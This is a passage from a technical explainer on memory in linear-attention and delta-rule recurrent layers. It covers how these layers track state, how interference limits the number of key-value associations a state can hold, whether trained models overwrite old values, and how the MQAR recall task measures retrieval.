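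This is the clearest case of a state that isn't a store of written values, but that is because the task's tokens carry no content to remember and only determine which reflections to apply. Howe points out that the added term carries content in a language model, so it isn't sensible to train one without that term.

Written values can even help with tracking. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers programs that shuffle a list with some uncertainty and occasionally reveal an entry. Uncertain shuffles blur the state, as the average of Paris and Oslo did above. If the state keeps separate probabilities for each position, an ordinary write of a revealed entry can restore the blurred probabilities. If it instead keeps one probability for each of the 120 possible orders of five items, a revealed entry still leaves 24 possible orders, so a simple write can't restore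 the right one.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares versions of Gated DeltaNet, alone and combined with attention, on short artificial programs that test recall, state tracking, or both. Restricting the transitions so that they could no longer reverse signs had little effect on pure recall but substantially harmed state tracking and the combined task. The same kind of state can thus support both functions, and which one it serves depends partly on the task.

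It is less clear how much ordinary language models compute in this way. The standard forms of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention keep β below 1 and their gates positive, which rules out exact reflections. *Complex KDA* reports that a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with wider ranges for β and the gates, learned to use β above 1 in every layer and rotations mainly in the first two. But its average score on reasoning tasks was 54.06%, against 54.09% for the standard version, and Siems and colleagues say that the function of the extended ranges remains unclear. Grazzi and colleagues found that extending the range helped DeltaNet on code and mathematics, where tracking seems more useful, but made its predictions on general text slightly worse.

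### What a reader of the state should find

The swap between Anna and Ben can distinguish the views. Suppose a researcher has recorded the key for Anna's home and multiplies S by it after the swap. The read should resemble Paris, the last value written under that key, if S is a memory, and Oslo if S holds a running result. A researcher who compares reads only with written values would count Oslo as an error, even though it is the correct answer.

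Several layers together can put Oslo under Anna's key with ordinary writes, so finding it there wouldn't settle the question. A lower layer could retrieve Ben's city at the swap token, and a higher layer could then write it under Anna's key. The researcher would need to check whether any token wrote Oslo there. A simple chain like this needs another layer for each further swap, so long sequences of swaps make a better test than single swaps.

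Many computations would also be harder to read from the state than this one. If the state represents the order of four items as the orientation of a cube, no key returns the position of one item. Researchers would have to learn the code, for instance by training a decoder on states whose correct results are known. The code can also depend on what the model has to output. Howe's models had to give one item's position through a linear readout and needed three reflections for four items, whereas DeltaProduct output the whole order and needed two. State matrices that look different may also represent the same result.

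If the layer is a learned mixer, a recorded key has no special status. In a head with reversed signs, Anna's key would return the negative of the vector for Paris, and a researcher could learn that the sign doesn't matter only by checking the output matrix. With an inner network, the researcher would also need φ as it was when the layer wrote the pair. Even a successful read would prove little about an additive layer, since multiplying S by a stored key returns the stored value plus interference whether or not the model ever reads S that way. The mixer view therefore allows for values that a researcher can recover from S but that the model's own queries never retrieve.

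## Interference: how many associations one state can hold

In the two-pair example, each read from the additive state returned the right value plus 0.6 of the other, because the two keys overlapped by 0.6. A trained head writes thousands of pairs under keys that nobody chose by hand, so estimating its interference requires treating the keys statistically.

### The noise in a read

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, make this estimate for random keys. Suppose that S holds the pair (kᵢ, vᵢ) and N other pairs, all written additively. The keys have unit length, the values all have the same length, and their directions are random and independent. A read with kᵢ gives

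S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

The signal is vᵢ and the noise is the sum. We can find the typical size of one overlap kⱼ·kᵢ by choosing axes so that kᵢ lies along the first one. The overlap is then the first component of kⱼ. The squares of kⱼ's d_k components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square averages 1/d_k.

Overlaps are positive as often as negative. When we square the length of the whole sum, the products of different terms therefore average to zero, and only the N squared terms remain. The noise has an average squared length of N|v|²/d_k, and dividing by the squared length of the signal gives

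noise² / signal² ≈ N / d_k

Zhong and colleagues get the same ratio when keys and values have independent Gaussian components. Both versions assume that the query equals a stored key, so any mismatch adds further error.

With d_k = 128, eight other pairs produce noise a quarter as long as the signal, and 32 produce noise half as long. The noise is as long as the signal with 128 other pairs and 2.8 times as long with 1,000. It grows gradually as pairs are added. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) describes this as an advantage of such states, because a memory that evicts whole entries loses some of them completely.

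Softmax attention has far less interference under the same assumptions because the exponential magnifies the gap between the matching key's score and all the others. Zhong and colleagues approximate the ratio as N divided by about 900 million for d_k = 128 and the usual scaling of dot products by 1/√d_k.

### Returning a vector and picking it from a list

Random keys are a poor choice for returning values exactly. With 128 orthogonal keys, the noise would be zero, and the exact regression solution only requires that no key be a linear combination of the others. With more than d_k keys, at least one key must be a linear combination of the others. In the two-pair example, (0, 1) equals 1.25k₂ − 0.75k₁, so a matrix that returns the right values for k₁ and k₂ must return (−0.75, 1.25) for (0, 1). It can also store a third pair with key (0, 1) only if that pair's value is (−0.75, 1.25). A state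 can therefore return at most d_k arbitrary values exactly, whichever update rule is used.

A language model rarely needs the exact vector, because it chooses a token from a vocabulary. It may be enough for the read to resemble the right value more than it resembles any other candidate. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, study this weaker requirement for a d × d state holding n pairs. They score candidate j for key kᵢ by the dot product vⱼ·(S kᵢ) and require the right value to score highest for all n keys.

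A rough calculation gives the limit. The right value scores about 1. The noise points in no particular direction, so only a small part of it lies along any one wrong candidate, whose score has a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times bigger, where log is the natural logarithm. It reaches 1 when

d² = 2 n log n

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this threshold becomes exact as the matrix grows, if all keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors. A suitable matrix almost certainly exists for slightly fewer pairs than the threshold, and almost certainly doesn't for slightly more. The threshold therefore grows nearly in proportion to d², the number of entries in the matrix, while the limit for exact return grows only with d.

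A recurrent layer may not reach the threshold, because the construction in the proof requires knowing all the pairs at once. The matrix starts as a sum of outer products, and a small reserved block is then used to correct the pairs that came out wrong. Barnfield and colleagues' proof that the plain sum succeeds requires d² to exceed 8 n log n.

They also consider a still weaker requirement, in which the right value only has to appear on a shortlist that later layers can narrow down. The table applies these results to a 128 × 128 state. Its last three rows are approximate because the theorems are about much larger matrices.

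| What the reads must achieve | Number of pairs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Return every value exactly | 128 | no key is a combination of the others |
| Rank every right value first, using a plain sum | about 350 | independent Gaussian keys and values |
| Rank every right value first, using the best matrix | about 1,160 | independent Gaussian keys and values |
| Rank nearly every right value in the top tenth | about 4,000 | independent Gaussian keys and values |

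At 350 pairs, the noise in each read is about 1.7 times as long as the signal. A researcher who compared the read with the stored vector would call the read a failure, although the model could still pick the right answer every time.

### What layers hold when trained to recall

Trained keys are neither random nor independent, so experiments are needed to test whether these limits apply in practice. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models on MQAR with a vocabulary of 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet each retrieved about one pair for every 32 entries of the state. At that rate, a model with a 128 × 128 state would retrieve about 512 pairs, which is between the table's figures for a plain sum and for the best matrix.

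This ratio held when Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the state size from 256 to 4,096 entries. With the state size fixed, changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million or the number of heads from 1 to 16 mostly had little effect. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, as we would expect from interference.

They then trained a single layer with a state the same size as that of one layer in their 340-million-parameter language models. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them and linear attention retrieved 3,018.

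In the 2021 experiments of Schlag and colleagues, linear attention began to fail at about d_k pairs. This result probably differs from the MQAR results because their models had to reproduce the stored vector as closely as possible, whereas models in MQAR choose from a list.

The delta rule had little effect on how many items a layer held, but it shifted recall toward recent ones. When small models had to copy a string of random tokens, layers with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention, the ratio was 0.88. In the two-pair example, the newer pair was also exact and the older one distorted.

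Forget gates made more difference at larger sizes. A layer of linear attention correctly copied 3,743 of 4,096 random tokens, DeltaNet 3,701 and Gated DeltaNet 3,605, but Kimi Delta Attention only 1,988. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that many of Kimi Delta Attention's channels had never learned to keep their content, so the layer had less usable memory than its size suggests. The task needs no forgetting, which puts a layer with 128 separate gates at a disadvantage.

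### How many directions a language model uses

These layers were trained only on recall. In ordinary language models, researchers have measured how many directions of the state carry content. In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) divide the stable rank of S by its maximum possible value and treat the result as the share of the memory in use. They confirmed earlier reports that this share is low in a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, where S has a few large singular values and a tail of small ones.

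A low share u makes reads more sensitive to errors in the query. Nazari and Rusch prove that, in the worst case, the state multiplies a query's relative error by at least 1/√u. A 128 × 128 state with a stable rank of 8 has u = 1/16, so the relative error grows at least fourfold for some queries. This happens when the intended query lies along a weak direction of S and the error lies along a strong one.

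They then removed key channels, and the matching query channels, from trained models with 370 million to 9 billion parameters. They could often remove about half of the channels with only a modest increase in perplexity, even before any retraining. They had to remove whole channels instead of the weakest directions because the short convolutions filter each channel separately, and rotating the axes would mix the channels.

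Perplexity is a weak test of whether half the memory was empty. In a sample of web text, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same context, so a model could lose much of its recall on such tokens with little change in its average prediction error. Nazari and Rusch also tested long-context retrieval. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B preserved it after pruning, but they suggest that its attention layers may be responsible.

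Stable rank can also understate how many directions of a state are usable. A state with one singular value of 10 and 127 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of only 2.3, but a query orthogonal to the strong direction would still read from the other 127 directions without interference from the strong one. Because most layers rescale their reads, a small read is still usable.

*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient measure on Qwen3-Next, counting every singular value larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 would look full by this measure, with a count of 128, but nearly empty by stable rank, which would be about 1.01.

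In Qwen3-Next, the rank of the state stays close to zero in about half of the recurrent heads and climbs to near the maximum of 128 in the rest. Each head stayed in the same group whether the text was prose, code or mathematics, so training seems to determine how much of its state a head fills.

Sun and colleagues found that low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning, while many high-rank heads were redundant. Removing heads on this basis cut Qwen3-Next's cache by 38.9% and left accuracy largely intact. This suggests that not every occupied direction in a state holds something useful. Perhaps high-rank heads accumulate remnants of many tokens that no later computation needs. The model also has attention layers that could make up for lost recall, so the result doesn't show that the removed heads stored nothing.

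Models also use their state unevenly across layers. *Anchor* (2026) reports that long-context recall in a test-time-training model depends on a small set of layers. Switching off the updates in the other 26 layers shrank the total state by a factor of 5.3 and left perplexity unchanged. The total state size can therefore greatly overstate how much memory a model uses.

### Sixty times as many slots

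If states are too small, enlarging them should improve recall. But enlarging an ordinary state adds computation at every token, because the layer reads and updates the whole state each time. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré et al., 2026) avoids this by giving S a very large number of columns, called slots, and using keys that are nonzero in only 64 of them. The layer applies the forget gate and the delta rule only to those 64 slots. Two keys with no slots in common don't overlap, so writing with one doesn't disturb what was written with the other.

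The layer produces a few short vectors, and each slot's score is the sum of one component from each vector, so the layer never computes a score for every slot. Two vectors of length 31 contain 62 numbers and can address 31 × 31 = 961 slots. Four vectors of lengths 15, 16, 16 and 15 also contain 62 numbers but can address 57,600 slots.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Cabannes and colleagues increased the slots per head from 961 to 57,600 while keeping the number of heads and the width of the keys the same. Average accuracy on eight needle-in-a-haystack tests, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, rose from 27.2% to 40.9%. Perplexity on code after a million tokens of context fell from 2.174 to 2.011.

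A larger state therefore improves accuracy, but with sixty times the storage, accuracy was only about one and a half times as high. In a separate test on a smaller model, increasing the memory from 42 million to 679 million entries raised the average score on a wider set of long-context tasks only from 20.2% to 21.5%.

The larger state also retains associations longer, because a slot fades only when a token writes to it. If each token wrote to 64 slots and writes were spread evenly, each slot would be written to about once every 15 tokens in a state with 961 slots, and about once every 900 tokens in a state with 57,600. Some of the gain may therefore come from slower fading, and some from the larger trained starting state, rather than from room for more associations.

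The hardest tests place the needle among many similar key-value pairs. On one, an 8-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet scored 1.0%, and the sparse version, with a state about 3,600 times as large, scored only 4.7%. Full attention scored 58.0%. To find the cause, Cabannes and colleagues varied the keys and the state size separately. Making the keys as distinct as possible raised accuracy roughly tenfold at a fixed state size, and enlarging the state also improved accuracy when the keys were fixed. Overlapping keys and limited state size were therefore both reducing accuracy, and overlap can be a problem even when the state has spare capacity.

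### Limiting damage to pairs that overlap twice

Under the delta rule, a write disturbs every association whose key overlaps with the new key, whatever its value. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* proposes an update that also takes the values into account. The layer first computes a single number, vᵀS k, which measures how strongly S already associates k with v. It then moves this number towards a target c, usually near 1:

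S ← S + β(c − vᵀS k) v kᵀ

The delta rule writes the vector v − S k, which includes a correction for whatever else S returned under k. This update writes only a multiple of v. For another pair (kᵢ, vᵢ), the strength of the association changes by

β(c − vᵀS k)(vᵢ·v)(k·kᵢ)

so the change is zero if either the keys or the values are at right angles.

In the two-pair example, the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. After the first write, S associates k₂ with v₂ at strength 0, so with β = c = 1 the layer adds v₂k₂ᵀ in full, giving the additive state [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. A read with k₁ returns (1, 0.6), which contains v₁ at full strength, whereas the delta rule had reduced it to 0.64. But the read still contains 0.6 of v₂. This layer's rule preserves the score of the correct value but leaves the interference in the rest of the vector, so it suits a model that picks from a list better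 than one that needs the exact value.

The layer also no longer replaces the old value when it writes a new one under the same key. Suppose the next token writes (0, 1) under k₁. The strength of this association is already 0.6, so the layer adds the missing 0.4. A read with k₁ then returns (1, 1), which still includes the old value in full. To remove the old value, the layer would have to write it again with a target of 0 or let it fade.

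The paper tests the rule in KronLSTM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. The table compares its accuracy on needle tests with that of a Gated DeltaNet model trained on the same amount of text.

| Surrounding text and value | Length | Gated DeltaNet | KronLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage | 4K | 100.0 | 66.2 |
| Repeated passage | 8K | 100.0 | 29.4 |
| Repeated passage | 16K | 99.2 | 11.6 |
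| Essays, number | 4K | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Essays, number | 8K | 45.6 | 60.4 |
| Essays, number | 16K | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Essays, UUID | 4K | 54.8 | 73.4 |
| Essays, UUID | 8K | 13.0 | 20.4 |
| Essays, UUID | 16K | 5.4 | 11.8 |

KronLSTM mostly does better than Gated DeltaNet when essays surround the needle. Unlike Gated DeltaNet, it has a separate forget gate for each key channel. These gates are unlikely to explain the difference, since Kimi Delta Attention has them too and found only 12.0% of the UUIDs at 4,000 tokens. On six retrieval tasks with real documents, KronLSTM's advantage shrinks to 0.5 percentage points (30.3% against 29.8%).

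KronLSTM does far worse with the repeated passage. The paper attributes this to leftover content that builds up under recurring keys, as we would expect from the small example. The delta rule subtracts this content each time a key recurs.

Performance still declines with length under both rules. Essays reduce Gated DeltaNet's performance far more than repeated text of the same length does, as in the earlier needle tests.

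### Full or poorly used

Poor recall over long text, such as essays, does not necessarily mean that the state is full. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) tested models converted from transformers and suggests that states like DeltaNet's become "saturated" or "noisy". Its converted DeltaNet scored 0.0% on the repeated-passage test at 2,000 tokens. But the DeltaNet that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch, with the same update rule, scored 98.8% on this type of test at 8,000 tokens. A repeated passage also contains little to fill a state with, so poor training of the converted model seems a likelier cause than lack of room.

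In *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, Cui (2026) placed a cache of exact entries beside a delta-rule state. The combined model was much more robust than Gated DeltaNet on needle tests of up to 32,000 tokens, and it also beat a version whose cache simply kept recent tokens. The state alone was evidently not returning what these tests required. But because the cache bypasses S, these results also can't show whether the needles were missing from S or stored there but not retrievable with the query.

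The best evidence comes from changing the training while keeping the state the same size. Lindqvist and Orvieto asked their DeltaNet language model to reproduce a passage of 4,096 tokens that it had just read. They gave it the correct preceding tokens at each step, so it could guess about half of the next tokens even without having seen the passage. Reading the passage first barely improved its accuracy. After further training on copying, the same model got 99.8% of the tokens right. Its state had no more entries than before, so the size of the state hadn't caused the original failure.

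The retraining that produced this ability also reduced the model's accuracy when it had no passage to copy from, from 49.4% to 22.4%. Gentler recall training that included ordinary text also improved needle retrieval, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The language model may not have used its memory because recall seldom helps predict web text.

Copy training changes both what a layer writes and how it reads, so it doesn't show where the original model lost the passage. Researchers could test this with fixed weights by having a model such as Gated DeltaNet read a needle followed by a long essay, with the write strength set to zero for every essay token in its recurrent layers. If the model now retrieves the needle, S had held it and later writes had interfered with it or erased it. If not, the layer probably never stored the needle under a key that matches its query, and a larger state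 wouldn't help.

Needles can be lost in noise before the memory is full if the essay's keys crowd into a small part of the space. The noise formula lets us check for this using the keys' mean squared overlap, which is 1/128 for random keys with 128 dimensions. If the recorded keys come close to this figure and the head has written far more than the roughly 500 pairs that trained layers can hold in a state of this size, the state is full. If the mean squared overlap is 1/16 instead, reads from an additive state are as noisy as if the keys had only 16 dimensions. Spreading the keys out to the random level would then reduce the noise's magnitude by a factor of about 2.8 without enlarging S.

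## Overwriting: whether trained models replace old associations

When a text corrects an earlier statement, the old association should disappear from the state. The delta rule fully replaces the old value only when the old and new keys match and the write is at full strength. How much of the old value remains in a trained model depends on how close the model comes to meeting both conditions.

### Two values under one key

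Hu simulated overwriting with keys that don't quite match. Hu wrote an old value and then a new one to an empty state at full write strength, using random vectors of length 1 for both values. Each write used its own noisy copy of the same 128-component key, made by adding random noise to every component and rescaling the result to unit length. Hu then read the state with the noise-free key and calculated a margin, the read's cosine with the new value minus its cosine with the old one. The margin is about 1 if the read returns only the new value and 0 if it favours neither.

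The second column of the table follows from the noise level σ, because two noisy copies of the same key have an overlap of about 1/(1 + 128σ²).

| Noise per component | Overlap of the two written keys | Margin, delta rule | Margin, additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.949 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.384 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0 |

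The additive margins stayed within 0.001 of zero, because both values enter the state with equal weight and nothing marks which is newer. The delta rule always favours the newer value, but that value's advantage shrinks roughly in line with the overlap. At a noise level of 0.10, the read still contains the old value at about 56% of the new one's strength.

A query that matches the old key exactly is a harder case. Suppose that the state holds v_old under k₁, and a token then writes v_new at full strength under k₂, which has an overlap of c with k₁. A read with k₁ returns

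(1 − c²) v_old + c v_new

The new value has the larger share only if c is above about 0.62. In the two-pair example, c was 0.6 and the read with k₁ was (0.64, 0.6). If the two values had stood for Paris and Rome, the read would still have contained slightly more of Paris than of Rome after Anna's move.

The other condition is a strong write. Hu works out the case in which all keys are identical, the two values are at right angles, and the text states the old value r times and then the new value r times. Each write closes a fraction β of the remaining gap, so after the first r writes the read is (1 − q) v_old, with q = (1 − β)ʳ. The next r writes shrink this by a factor of q and build up the new value in the same way:

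S k = (1 − q)(q v_old + v_new), margin = (1 − q)/√(1 + q²)

With β = 0.01, one write of each value gives a margin of 0.007, ten give 0.07, and a hundred give 0.60. Reaching 0.9 takes 234 writes of each value, compared with 23 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.5. For small β, the number of writes needed grows in proportion to 1/β.

Even a weak delta rule replaces a well-established fact in fewer writes than additive writing does. If the state already returns the old value in full, the new value overtakes it once (1 − β)ⁿ falls below one half, where n is the number of new writes. This takes one write if β is above 0.5, 7 writes at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 0.01, however often the old fact appeared in the text. An additive state that had received Paris 1,000 times would need 1,001 writes of Rome.

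### Removing the correction from a trained model

Hu also examined two released models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, that use TTT-Linear, the version of Sun and colleagues' test-time-training layer whose inner network is a single matrix. Hu measured the step size multiplied by the squared length of the key, which corresponds to β in the plain delta rule. The median for each layer was between 0.001 and 0.042. Under the plain rule with these values, a new value would need between 17 and about 550 writes to overtake an old one that was fully stored.

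Hu warns against treating such figures as the revision times of these models, because TTT-Linear doesn't use the plain rule. It computes the updates for each block of 16 tokens from the same starting state. It also normalises each read before comparing it with the target, by subtracting the mean, rescaling to a fixed size, and applying a trained gain and offset to each component.

The plain delta rule works by shrinking the old value, but TTT-Linear normalises the read, so the read's size does not affect the error and shrinking it brings no improvement. Hu proves that the term for the normalised read almost cancels out of the gradient when all gains have the same magnitude, as they do at the start of training. In the trained models the gains differ, and the part of the gradient that comes from the current prediction (including the offset) averaged about a quarter the size of the whole gradient.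 Training had therefore given the layer an explicit correction that it initially lacked.

To test how much this correction matters, Hu removed it from every update while the models predicted 49 separate 2,048-token passages of *War and Peace*. Removing it also changes the size of each update, so Hu ran a second version that rescaled each token's gradient to its original size. In a third version, the state never changed. The table gives the perplexities.

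| Updates while reading | 760M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Correction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Correction removed, size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |

With the size restored, removing the correction, which subtracts the models' current prediction, raised perplexity by only 2.8% to 2.9%, while freezing the state multiplied perplexity by 4.2 to 4.5. These models rely heavily on writing to the state but, on this text, rely little on the correction.

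This doesn't show that trained models rarely replace old values. The remaining gradient still depends on the state, because the normalisation removes most of the target's component in the direction of the current read. The update therefore turns the read towards the target instead of adding to it regardless of the state, and this can also displace an old value. A novel also rarely requires a model to revise a stated fact, so a model could lose that ability entirely and still predict most of the book's words as well as before.

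Removing the correction did little harm or even helped near the start of each passage, and the harm generally grew later on. Outdated content building up in the state would produce this pattern, but Hu points out that the experiment didn't include conflicting facts and so can't identify the cause. The experiment also used only one book, which may have been in the models' training data.

### How strongly other layers write

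Bui and colleagues measured write strengths in layers closer to the plain delta rule. A write's strength is the fraction by which it shrinks the gap between what the layer reads at the write's key and the new value. In Kimi Delta Attention this fraction is β, since the keys have unit length. In Bui and colleagues' Kalman layers, it depends on how uncertain the layer's estimate is in the direction of the key.

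They recorded this fraction across the layers, heads and tokens of 750-million-parameter Kimi Delta Attention and Diagonal KDN models, before training and after training on 50 billion tokens. Their table of averages covers Diagonal KDN at four settings of the factor that multiplies the recorded evidence.

| Evidence factor | Average write strength before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 0.943 |
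| 11.3 (the square root of 128) | 0.743 | 0.891 |
| 128 (the default) | 0.630 | 0.826 |
| 512 | 0.580 | 0.805 |

At the default setting, an average write leaves about 17% of the old value under the same key. One correction would therefore be enough if it produced nearly the same key as the original statement. Training also raised the write strength at every setting, so initialization alone doesn't explain the strong writes.

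The averages cover all tokens, most of which don't correct anything. They don't measure how strongly the model writes when a text revises a fact, or how much the keys for the old and new statements overlap. If the old value is fully stored and the write strength is 0.826, the overlap would have to exceed about 0.71 for a read with the old key to return more of the new value than of the old one.

Bui and colleagues regard frequent strong writing as a fault because it can destroy an association that earlier tokens had confirmed. Tracking one uncertainty per channel makes the problem worse. Without the evidence factor, Diagonal KDN would repeat a write under a key with 128 equal components at a strength of 0.498, whereas the exact Kalman filter described earlier would use 1/3.

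Raising the factor from 1 to 128 lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 15.51 to 14.15, while perplexity on WikiText hardly changed (18.69 against 18.64). A model may thus benefit when old associations are harder to replace, perhaps because ordinary texts repeat facts much more often than they correct them. Training on such texts is therefore less likely to produce a layer that always returns the latest value.

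Li and colleagues' measurements also suggest that layers don't always rely on replacement at the same key. In the heads of their layer whose memory hardly fades, erasure at the separate address was about three times as strong as the correction at the write key. Neither strength can exceed 1, so the correction must typically be well below full strength in these heads, where old content would otherwise last longest. Kimi Delta Attention has no separate erase address, and its slow-fading heads may write more strongly.

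### Training without the correction

Removing a term from a finished model disrupts weights that had adapted to it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by training variants of Gated DeltaNet-2 from scratch. Some variants replaced the full layer's erase gate b or write gate w with a single number, its average over the channels, or forced both gates to be equal. Another dropped the correction altogether and wrote additively:

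S ← S D + (w ⊙ v)kᵀ

This variant has no old value to read before writing, so it applies b to the query instead. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters, equal state sizes and no attention layers, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are percentages, except for perplexity.

| Variant | Number needle, 4K | Hardest single needle, 2K | Several needles, 4K | Real documents | WikiText perplexity |
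|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 93.0 | 89.8 | 37.8 | 29.88 | 15.90 |
| Single write strength | 92.1 | 84.6 | 35.2 | 29.51 | 16.12 |
| Equal erase and write gates | 91.8 | 85.2 | 35.1 | 29.52 | 16.07 |
| Single erase strength | 90.6 | 71.4 | 30.6 | 28.92 | 16.55 |
| No correction | 85.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 | 29.08 | 16.28 |

Removing the correction lowered scores on the three needle tests by 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 percentage points, but lowered scores for retrieval from real documents by less than one point. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that the additional gates alone can't explain the full layer's retrieval scores.

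In the same table, the variant with a single erase strength still corrects every write, but it did no better than the additive variant on two of the three needle tests and had worse perplexity. Correction alone was therefore not enough to produce the advantage. Part of the additive variant's performance may come from applying b to its queries, which the other variants don't do.

More importantly for overwriting, these tests don't require the model to replace anything, because each needle pairs a key with one value that stays the same throughout the text. The correction can still help by removing interference under a new key, as it did for the second pair in the two-pair example. The ablations are therefore better evidence that the delta rule reduces interference than that trained models use it to update facts.

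The smaller differences should also be treated with caution, because the ablations compare single training runs. On the hardest single-needle test at 2,000 tokens, Hatamizadeh and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet-2 found the needle in 89.8% of cases and their Kimi Delta Attention model in 63.2%. Bui and colleagues trained their own Gated DeltaNet-2 with the same number of parameters and training tokens, and it scored 64.4%, below the 77.2% of their Kimi Delta Attention model. The two groups ranked the designs in opposite orders, though their models and test texts weren't identical.

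### A fact followed by its correction

No published test seems to have checked whether a pretrained delta-rule model's state still holds the old value after the model reads a fact and then its correction. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues used keys that recurred with new values, but they trained small models specifically for that task. Li and colleagues mention fact correction and variable reassignment as reasons for a separate erase address, but report no separate score for either. In October 2026, Hu listed a controlled revision task as future work for TTT models.

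The closest tests of whether trained models replace old associations examine how language models answer questions about changing values. *Unable to Forget* (2025) uses a stream of interleaved updates to several keys. In one example, the value for "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape, and the model has to give the last one.

*When Context Changes* (2026) found that 331 of 333 wrong answers to prompts that repeatedly reassigned a variable were old values of that variable. Models of around 70 billion parameters still made mistakes after 64 reassignments. They made none on prompts of the same length without reassignments, so the reassignments rather than the length caused the mistakes.

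Such errors can occur without a failure to overwrite. Softmax attention keeps every old value in its cache, so a transformer has to pick out the latest one and can pick the wrong one. In the hybrid models that use the delta rule, a correct answer doesn't show that the old value was overwritten either, because the attention layers may have supplied the answer. In a task with eight key-value pairs, *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that a Qwen3.5 hybrid's ability to retrieve the value appeared abruptly at one softmax layer.

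A better test would use a pretrained model with only recurrent layers, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet. Its wrong answers alone would help distinguish the delta rule from additive updates. Suppose a text gives one key a series of new values, and each write has a strength of 0.8. Under the delta rule, if the keys are identical, the latest value has a weight of 0.8 in the read, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.032. Most errors should therefore return the value just before the latest. An additive state would give all the values equal weight. Forget gates also favour recent values, but their effect depends on how many tokens have passed. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting more text between the updates. This should strengthen the preference for recent values if it comes from the gates, and change it much less if it comes from the delta rule.

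To test whether the old value has left the state, researchers could have the model read that Anna lives in Paris and, some sentences later, that she lives in Rome. In a control text, the second statement would be that Ben lives in Rome. For each head, they would record the keys and write strengths at both statements, and read the state with the first key immediately before and after the second statement. If the head replaces values, the vector it wrote for Paris should shrink sharply in the first text and much less in the control. A similar decline in both texts would suggest fading or interference. If the Paris vector remains in every head but the model still answers Rome, the state holds both cities and the model selects the newer one when it reads the state.

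The answer might still not depend on replacement in the state, so the final step would be to prevent that replacement. Researchers would run Anna's text again and, only at the tokens that state her move, write βv kᵀ instead of β(v − S k)kᵀ in every recurrent layer. As a control, they would make the same change at unrelated tokens. If the model went back to answering "Paris" much more often after the first change than after the second, it had been relying on the delta rule to replace the old fact.

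## Retrieval: whether queries fetch what keys stored

Replacing Paris with Rome under Anna's key helps only if a later question about Anna produces a query close to that key. Researchers usually test retrieval with MQAR, the recall task behind many of the scores above, but a model can do well on MQAR for reasons largely unrelated to how it updates its state.

### What MQAR tests

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues designed MQAR for *Zoology* (2023) after comparing 17 language models, some using attention and others gated convolutions. Only 6.4% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text, but these tokens accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between the two groups. Older recall tests had missed the convolutional models' weakness because they tested one value at a fixed position and used fewer than 50 different tokens. MQAR tests several values at varying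 positions, with a vocabulary of thousands.

A text in the task might begin "Anna Paris Ben Oslo Carla Rome". When "Ben" appears again, the model must predict "Oslo". The real task uses arbitrary tokens and makes new pairs for each text, so the model can't memorise the answers during training.

In a model with a single recurrent layer, a value from far back can reach the output only through the state S. A correct answer then shows that S carried the value, but not that the recurrent update linked it to its key. If the input pairs "Anna" with "Paris", the two are separate tokens, and without a short convolution the layer computes both the key and the value of each write from one token. At "Paris", it would store a vector for Paris under a key for Paris. A later read with a key for Anna would return what the layer stored at "Anna", before the city had appeared.

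*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) puts both members of a pair into the same token, so one layer of linear attention can solve the task by using the first member as key and query and the second as value. In MQAR, the two members are in separate tokens, and some part of the model has to bring them together first.

### A filter that joins neighbouring tokens

A short convolution can do this before anything enters the state. Wang and colleagues give a construction that needs a filter only two tokens long. If xₜ is the vector for token t, the filter sets the key to the previous token's vector, while the value and the query are the current token's:

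kₜ = xₜ₋₁, vₜ = qₜ = xₜ

After "Anna Paris Ben Oslo", an additive state holds

S = p aᵀ + b pᵀ + o bᵀ

where a, p, b and o are the vectors for the four tokens. If they have unit length and are at right angles, the query b returns o, which is Oslo. The state also holds a useless pair, Ben under Paris, because the filter joins every token to the one before it.

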